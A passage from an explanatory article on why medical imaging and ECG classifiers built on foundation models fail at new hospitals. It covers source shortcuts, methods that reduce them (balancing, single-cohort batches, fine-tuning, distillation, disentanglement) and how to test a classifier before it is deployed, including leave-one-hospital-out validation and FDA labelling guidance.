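| Shanghai | yes | 14.3 | 7.4 | 0.659 | 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | no | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| PTB-XL (Germany) | no | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

With mixed batches, the classifiers failed on the two cohorts that were familiar to the foundation model but not to the classifier, and worked on the two that were new to both.

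This could happen because the training method is contrastive. In a mixed batch, the network can use the cohort to help match a patient's ECGs, which pushes the pretraining cohorts apart in embedding space. A classifier fitted to Boston's region then has little basis for classifying recordings in Brazil's. In a single-cohort batch, recognising the cohort doesn't help the network match ECGs.

In Khattak and colleagues' experiment, mixing cohorts within a batch reduced generalisation. They conclude that combining cohorts in pretraining has this effect, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because both networks learned from the same four cohorts and only one failed. They did not repeat the cross-cohort test with a network pretrained on a single cohort. The result therefore doesn't contradict the advantage of broad pretraining in brain MRI.

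In a two-dimensional map, the mixed-batch embeddings clustered by cohort, and the Brazilian recordings split into two groups that matched the two types of recording device. The map for single-cohort batches showed no clusters, though a probe might still have identified the source. Filling each batch from one cohort also can't stop a network from using differences between devices within that cohort. The method requires a source label for every recording in pretraining but no diagnoses. It has yet to show the same benefit for predicting disease.

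### Fine-tuning pathology models

Pretraining a foundation model again is expensive, so some researchers adjust the weights of a finished one. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, published in July 2026, applies the same method to ten pathology encoders. The paper comes from researchers at Waiv, which develops and releases such models. Fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB robustness index, where a higher value means biology outweighs the medical centre, from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows six of the models, with their average scores on Patho-Bench, a set of slide-level tasks such as predicting mutations and survival.

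| Model | Index before | Index after | Patho-Bench before | Patho-Bench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | 53.3 | 55.0 |

All ten models improved on both measures. Nine improved on a benchmark for predicting gene activity from tissue images, and eight improved on a set of patch-level tasks. The paper's headline performance gain of 43% refers to the models' rankings. The scores themselves rose much less, by an average of 1.7 points on Patho-Bench. Even these smaller gains suggest that the models did not lose useful biological information when the influence of the source was reduced.

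The five medical centres in the lymph-node part of PathoROB supplied no slides for fine-tuning. The team clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of slides from these centres without using labels. Before fine-tuning, the clusters matched the centre and had no relation to whether a patch contained tumour. After fine-tuning, they matched tumour status and had no relation to the centre. This is good evidence that the effect extends to unfamiliar laboratories, but the team measured only how the embeddings were arranged, not how accurately a diagnostic classifier works when it is moved between hospitals. Grisi and colleagues found that the index predicts performance at new centres less well than it predicts reliance on a shortcut.

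The team also tested whether H-Optimus-0 could match images of the same piece of tissue from different scanners. After fine-tuning, the model matched images better at its last layer and reached a given accuracy about eight layers earlier. The paper infers that correcting finished embeddings cannot remove the scanner's effect entirely, but it reports no direct comparison with such corrections.

### How a stain-consistency objective works

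Waiv's paper calls its recipe "label-free" but does not state the objective, so outsiders can test the two models it released (versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k) but can't reproduce the training. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, describe an objective with a similar aim in full. For each training image, the method

1. makes two copies and randomly alters the strength of the stains in each, so that they show the same tissue in different colours;
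2. passes both copies through the same network;
3. penalises the network for wrong diagnoses and for differences between the two copies.

In outline, the quantity that training minimises is

diagnostic error + a × difference between embeddings + b × difference between predictions

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. The second term alone would not be enough, since a network could satisfy it by giving every image the same embedding. The diagnostic error discourages that. Two further steps randomly vary the contrast and average level of the network's internal features, and align the features of each diagnosis across sources.

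Hua and Zhou built five artificial "centres" by recolouring one public collection of oral tissue images, then left out each centre in turn. Their training objective raised the AUROC of a classifier trained on a frozen pathology foundation model's features from 0.923 to 0.934. But all their methods fell to chance when tested on 150 patients from other institutions, whose images were at a different magnification. They attribute this to the change of scale, which recolouring cannot imitate. A test that simulates the same variations as the training won't reveal such a weakness.

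### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation is a cheaper way to adjust a model. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning trains a million numbers, while low-rank adaptation trains only 16,000 if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. A variant called DoRA also adjusts the length of each column of weights separately from its direction.

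In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) found that existing pathology models lost performance on external data and often encoded which dataset an image came from. They then trained a DoRA adapter for such models on strongly altered images, and the resulting features showed fewer signs of the dataset. They say only that these features may be more robust, so it is too early to say that the adapter prevents failures at new hospitals.

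### Learning from a clean teacher

Developers who train a network for one diagnosis can use a small, carefully chosen dataset to guide it through a large, confounded one. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first train a "teacher" network on images without the shortcut. They then attach simple classifiers to several layers of the teacher and of a second network, the "student", which learns from the confounded images. The student's training minimises

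diagnostic error + sum over layers of KL(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are the same. The comparison covers intermediate layers because shortcuts can affect a network's early layers. A network became overconfident in its first layers when the shortcut was faint noise, and in later layers when the shortcut was a small square in the image.

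In the main experiments, the teacher learned from 20% of the data. Boland and colleagues added noise or squares to the remaining images so that these additions matched the diagnosis, in some tests perfectly. The table gives the AUROC for the noise shortcut on test images without noise in two tasks, detecting a collapsed lung and detecting a malignant skin lesion. The external images came from different collections, MIMIC for X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k for skin.

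| Training | Chest X-ray | Chest X-ray, external | Skin | Skin, external |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, without the shortcut | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| With a teacher | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Using the teacher recovered most of the lost performance. Comparing only the final predictions worked less well. On chest X-rays where noise was equally common in both classes, it gave an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.69 when five intermediate layers were compared. Even then, the student still depended somewhat on the noise: its detection rate for collapsed lungs differed by 38 percentage points between images with and without noise, compared with 13 points for a network trained on clean images.

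The comparison gives the method one advantage over the ordinary network, because only the teacher had clean images. The main results also don't show how well the teacher would have performed alone, which matters when the remaining data are perfectly confounded.

The clean set can be small. A teacher trained on 56 skin images still reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut, although larger sets worked better. Making sure the set is clean is harder. When the noise appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images, the student did noticeably worse. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut looks like could easily miss that many affected images.

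### Separating disease from confounder

Feature disentanglement divides a network's embedding into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the confounder. In Müller and Berens' experiments, each part held two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and training minimised

prediction error for both tasks + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is higher when images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another is mutual information, which has no simple formula here, so a second network has to estimate it during training.

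The table shows results from the reversed test described earlier. The confounder was the patient's sex in the chest X-rays and an artificial filter in the retinal scans. Balancing meant repeating images from the rarer combinations, which avoids discarding data.

| Method | AUROC, fluid around the lungs | AUROC, deposits under the retina | Training time, X-ray / retina (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
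| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 / 5 |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 / 6 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 / 11 |
| Balancing and distance correlation | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 / 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 / 76 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 / 11 |

For the X-rays, nearly all the improvement came from balancing. Adding distance correlation made sex much harder to predict from the disease part of the embedding, lowering a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 67% to 54%, where chance is 50%. But the AUROC for disease rose by only 0.01, well within the variation between repeated runs. For the retinal scans, the combination improved more on balancing alone. It therefore makes sense to try balancing first, and to judge disentanglement by diagnostic performance rather than by how well it hides the confounder.

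### What each method needs

The methods need different kinds of data, and the tests behind them vary in how closely they resemble a move to a new hospital.

| Method | What it needs | Test at a source outside the training data | Source difference or confounder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing (Compton and colleagues) | source labels, and sick and healthy patients at every source | none | real hospitals |
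| Single-cohort batches (Khattak and colleagues) | source labels and a new pretraining run | two cohorts, for age and sex | real cohorts |
| Waiv's fine-tuning | access to weights; objective undisclosed | five centres, for the arrangement of embeddings | real centres |
| Low-rank adaptation (Bøe and colleagues) | access to weights and altered images | external datasets, with tentative results | real datasets |
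| Stain consistency (Hua and Zhou) | diagnoses and recoloured images | 150 patients, where it failed | simulated stains |
| Teacher distillation (Boland and colleagues) | a small clean dataset and control of training | other X-ray and skin collections | artificial noise and squares |
| Disentanglement (Müller and Berens) | a confounder label for every image and control of training | none | patient sex and an artificial filter |

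Stain consistency creates pairs by recolouring images, so it does not require scanning the same slide twice, but these pairs miss scanner differences that real pairs would capture.

Most hospitals fit only a small classifier to a frozen encoder. They can balance or reweight their own labelled data if they have recorded where each scan came from, but they depend on developers for an encoder that is less sensitive to source. A hospital that switches to a fine-tuned encoder also has to refit its classifiers, because weights fitted to the old embeddings do not apply to the new ones.

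## How should a model be tested before it is used at a new hospital?

The best evidence comes from testing a classifier on data from hospitals left out of its training, and then on a labelled sample of the new hospital's patients. Before those tests, several easier checks that need only the training data can show that a good score on data pooled across hospitals is misleading.

### Leaving out whole hospitals

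Ordinary cross-validation divides the pooled patients at random into, say, four parts, trains on three, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every part has the same hospitals and disease rates, so using a source shortcut improves the test score, as in the two-hospital example.

A leave-one-source-out test trains a classifier on all the hospitals but one and tests it on the one left out. The classifier cannot learn the disease rate at that hospital from the training data. All the test patients come from one hospital, so ranking one hospital's patients above another's can't raise the AUROC. A shortcut can still raise it if the shortcut works the same way at the omitted hospital. For example, a classifier might identify collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them.

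The hospital left out for testing must play no part in development. If a developer uses that hospital's scans to rescale the embeddings, or tries 20 encoders and keeps the one that does best there, the test will overestimate how well the model works at a new hospital. A developer who also needs to choose between models can leave out a second hospital for that purpose.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* tested how accurately each method estimates performance at a new hospital. The study combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of classifier to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm. It treated each source in turn as the "new hospital", used each method to estimate performance from the other four, and compared the estimates with the AUROC at the new source. In the table, a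 positive error means the estimate was too high.

| Classifier | Ordinary cross-validation: average error | Standard deviation | Leaving sources out: average error | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

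Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the performance of all four classifiers. When whole sources were left out for testing, the errors in the performance estimates averaged close to zero, but for three of the four classifiers they varied more than under ordinary cross-validation. A single estimate for the residual network could easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Five test sources are also too few to establish that the bias is zero, because the standard error of that network's average is about 0.06.

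Testing on one left-out hospital at a time can underestimate the final classifier's performance when there are few hospitals. Leaving out one of three removes a third of the variety in the training data, but the final classifier will learn from all three. Ordinary cross-validation remains suitable when several hospitals build a classifier only for their own use and their patients and equipment stay the same.

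### A sequence of tests

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least work. The table is for cases where the developer has recorded where each scan came from.

| Step | Warning sign | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tabulate the diagnosis by hospital, device and dataset | Disease rates differ, or one source has only sick or only healthy patients | A source shortcut would improve the training score |
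| 2. Score a classifier that knows only each patient's source | Its AUROC is close to the real classifier's | The pooled score is weak evidence that the classifier detects disease |
| 3. Report results within each source | They are much lower than the pooled score | Much of the pooled score comes from differences between sources |
| 4. Run the negative controls | An untrained encoder or simple features do as well | Pretraining has no demonstrated benefit for this task |
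| 5. Hold out whole sources | Results fall well below those within familiar sources | What the classifier learned doesn't carry over, for whatever reason |
| 6. Test a labelled sample from the new hospital | Ranking is poor, or there are too many false alarms or missed cases | The classifier is unsuitable there, or needs a new threshold |

The ECG collection shows why the first step is worthwhile. A network given only the diagnoses identified the source 62.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. The normal-rhythm label appeared on 85% of the European recordings but only 19% of those from Shaoxing and Ningbo in China. Such a large gap probably reflects labelling habits as well as differences between patients.

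In the second step, the developer assigns each patient a score equal to the disease rate of their source in the training set, then computes the AUROC of those scores.

For the controls, Zare proposes a reporting protocol for EEG foundation models. It asks researchers to split data by patient where they can, state what the encoder saw in pretraining, and test whether a probe can identify the dataset. It also sets four conditions for crediting a good result to the foundation model:

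1. The encoder does better than the strongest handcrafted features, on the same patients.
2. The confidence interval for that difference excludes zero.
3. The encoder's published pretraining data do not include the test collection or closely related recordings.
4. The encoder does better than an untrained copy, and the real labels give a higher score than shuffled ones. If researchers retrained the encoder, it must also beat a version retrained on scrambled labels.

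A claim must meet all four conditions before it is taken further. None of Zare's six tasks did. In one, every encoder had been pretrained on the test collection or on closely related recordings, so even a high score would not have shown that the model could handle unfamiliar data. Zare set the conditions after seeing the results and describes the protocol as a safeguard for evaluation, not a rule for deployment. The conditions test whether the encoder adds anything, and a classifier could meet all of them within one hospital and still fail at another.

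The shuffling control is more useful here if diagnoses are shuffled only among patients of the same hospital, rather than across the whole pool, because this preserves each hospital's disease rate. If the pooled AUROC stays high after retraining on the shuffled labels, the model can't be achieving that score by detecting disease.

### An imaginary audit

Suppose a developer has chest X-rays from 3,000 patients at three hospitals, North, East and West. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.83 in ordinary cross-validation. The developer then works through the sequence.

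| | North | East | West | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Sick patients | 600 | 200 | 50 | 850 |
| AUROC from the hospital's disease rate alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of the classifier | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| AUROC with an untrained encoder | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| AUROC with this hospital left out of training | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | |

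Knowing only the hospital gives 0.80, so the classifier's 0.83 is hardly an achievement. Of the 1,827,500 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, 24% involve two patients at the same hospital. The classifier ranks 62% of those pairs correctly, and 90% of the pairs that span two hospitals:

0.24 × 0.62 + 0.76 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

A doctor at North compares North's patients with each other, so 0.63 is the relevant figure for that doctor. The differences between the three hospitals' figures mean little. With only 50 sick patients, West's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.68.

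The results of the controls are more mixed. After shuffling within hospitals, the pooled AUROC is still about 0.80, which confirms that most of the pooled score comes from the hospital. But within each hospital the pretrained encoder beats the untrained one by 0.05 to 0.08, so pretraining seems to have captured some information about the disease. Most of that information carries over to hospitals left out of training, where the AUROC falls by only another 0.02 or 0.03.

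The developer now expects an AUROC of about 0.59 at a fourth hospital, South. Doctors there label 200 consecutive patients, of whom 60 are sick, and the classifier scores 0.58, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.67. This sample is too small to show whether the classifier beats chance, but it does rule out an AUROC of 0.83. The test uses consecutive patients because a sample of clear-cut cases would make the task too easy.

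If the AUROC had instead been 0.80 within each hospital and had fallen to 0.60 when that hospital was left out, differences in disease rates between hospitals could not explain the 0.80, and balancing those rates would probably not help much. The developer would then suspect unfamiliar equipment, an encoder that represents the disease differently at each hospital, or a shortcut inside the hospitals, such as the one Mount Sinai's two departments could have provided.

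### Thresholds and probabilities at the new hospital

A classifier can rank patients well at a new hospital and still make poor decisions there. Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 1.81, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The developer sets the threshold at 1.28, and a new hospital's scanner then shifts every score by the same amount.

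| Shift in every score | AUROC | Healthy patients flagged | Sick patients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 10% | 70% |
| +1 | 0.90 | 39% | 94% |
| −1 | 0.90 | 1% | 32% |

The AUROC doesn't show this, so the hospital has to count false alarms and missed cases in its own labelled sample. South's sample has 140 healthy patients, enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within about 5 percentage points, and 60 sick patients, enough to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about 12 percentage points.

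If doctors use the predicted probabilities themselves, the hospital should also compare the average prediction with the share of patients who are sick. A common correction is

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

where a raises or lowers all the predictions and b makes them more or less extreme. With a small sample it is safer to fit only a. Neither this correction nor a new threshold changes the ranking (as long as b is positive), so they can't rescue the classifier in the imaginary audit.

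Pathology laboratories can test for some of these shifts before they have many labels. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) recoloured slides from 738 people with colorectal cancer to imitate four extremes of real staining. They then ran 306 classifiers that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in the tumour. The gap between each classifier's best and worst AUROC across the original and recoloured slides ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. A higher AUROC on the original slides was only weakly associated with a smaller gap (correlation −0.28), so an accurate classifier could still be sensitive to staining.

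Classifiers built on UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more stable than those built on Virchow2, although Virchow2 had looked more robust in earlier studies. Ranking encoders therefore can't replace testing the finished classifier. Schoenpflug and colleagues advise laboratories to measure the range of colours and intensities in their own routine slides, then test the classifier at the edges of that range. Laboratories can later use the same measurements to check whether staining has drifted. But recolouring can't reproduce differences in fixation, section thickness or focus. The experiment also used AUROC, which would miss a shift like the one in the table.

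### When there are no outside data

A developer with data from one source can't leave a source out. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose estimating the loss from internal data alone. They train one network normally and a second on scrambled recordings. Scrambling moves an X-ray's pixels to random positions, or an ECG's measurements to random times. It destroys anatomy and waveforms but keeps the overall distribution of values, which often depends on the equipment. The estimate is

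estimated external AUROC = normal AUROC − scrambled AUROC + 0.5

If the scrambled network performs at chance, the estimate equals the normal AUROC. The better this network performs, the more the method subtracts from the normal AUROC. The table shows six of the 11 comparisons. Some published estimates differ from the formula's results by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Task | Normal | Scrambled | Estimate | Actual external AUROC |
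| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Scarring and inflammation of the lungs on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the normal internal AUROC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the second average, so the estimate's average absolute error across the 11 comparisons was slightly larger, at about 0.05. In three comparisons, the normal internal AUROC was at least as close as the estimate.

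The large error on ECGs exposes a weakness in the method. One of the two conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the voltage, so scrambled ECGs still contain real evidence of disease, which the method counts as bias. The method can also miss shortcuts that depend on shape or position, so its estimate is not a guaranteed minimum. Training a network on scrambled data can reveal that a shortcut is available, but it does not measure how much the normal network uses it. Ong Ly and colleagues still recommend testing on data from independent hospitals.

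If the new hospital can supply scans but no diagnoses, the developer can check whether they form the expected groups. Luu and Tuchinov tested this for MRI sequences, building on their finding that a probe transfers better when the differences between sequences point in similar directions across datasets. Their method

1. divides the new embeddings into as many clusters as there are sequences;
2. measures the direction from the centre of the dataset to each cluster;
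3. matches the clusters to the sequences in the training data so that the directions agree as closely as possible;
4. averages the cosines of the matched directions.

A low score is a sign that the probe may fail. Across the new datasets for a given encoder, the rank correlation between this score and actual performance averaged a modest 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.01 for two standard methods based on the probe's confidence. The correlation reached 0.79 for 3DINO and 0.92 for SAM-Med3D, whose embeddings form clear clusters. The probe's average confidence worked much better than the new score for choosing between encoders (0.91 against 0.11).

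The method requires the number of classes in the new data, and a disease that changes a small part of a scan is unlikely to form as clear a cluster as an MRI sequence does. Luu and Tuchinov note that even a few local labels allow a more direct check.

### Combining shortcut detectors

Software can automate part of an audit. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a free package with more than 20 methods for detecting possible shortcuts. Some train probes, some cluster the embeddings, and others compare error rates between groups. The package counts how many methods detect a possible shortcut, because a single method may give a misleading result.

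A benchmark tested 13 of the methods for detecting shortcuts. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. The false alarms disappeared when at least seven of the 12 methods that could run on the artificial data had to agree that there was a shortcut.

The researchers looked for traces of patients' sex, age and race in several models' embeddings of real chest X-rays, but did not look for traces of the hospital.

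| Attribute and collection | Flags from all 13 methods | Flags without the three unreliable ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, CheXpert | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 of 10 |
| Age and race, CheXpert | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 of 10 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 of 10 |
| Age and race, MIMIC-CXR | 5 | 2 of 10 |

Cajas and colleagues conclude that the embeddings consistently contain demographic information. The evidence for sex is good, since a probe identified it almost perfectly from one model's MIMIC-CXR embeddings. The evidence for race is weaker because probes did not detect it, and the five methods that flagged most often on X-rays include the three unreliable ones. A fourth raised false alarms every time once the artificial embeddings had 512 numbers, and many real embeddings are longer.

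Most of these methods test whether an embedding reveals an attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. As Cajas and colleagues acknowledge, finding the attribute in an embedding doesn't show that a classifier relies on it or does any harm. A developer could run the package with the hospital as the attribute, but it would probably flag nearly every embedding, so the developer would still need the within-hospital and held-out results to judge whether the classifier is usable.

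### What a manufacturer should report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, and its labelling recommendations match several of these steps. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state the data sources and study sites separately for development and validation, list the compatible input devices and scanning protocols, and report performance with confidence intervals.

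According to the draft, it is generally appropriate to report results separately by geographic site and by data collection equipment. Where relevant, the draft also calls for these breakdowns at each operating point, meaning each threshold at which the device can run. They could reveal a classifier that ranks patients well everywhere but raises far more false alarms on one manufacturer's scanner.

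These recommendations are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most came through a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on how to measure how well such devices perform in real use.

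A hospital can check whether the study sites described in a device's labelling have similar scanners, protocols and patients to its own. If none of them do, good average results from those sites are a poor guide, and the hospital should test the device on a larger local sample before relying on it.
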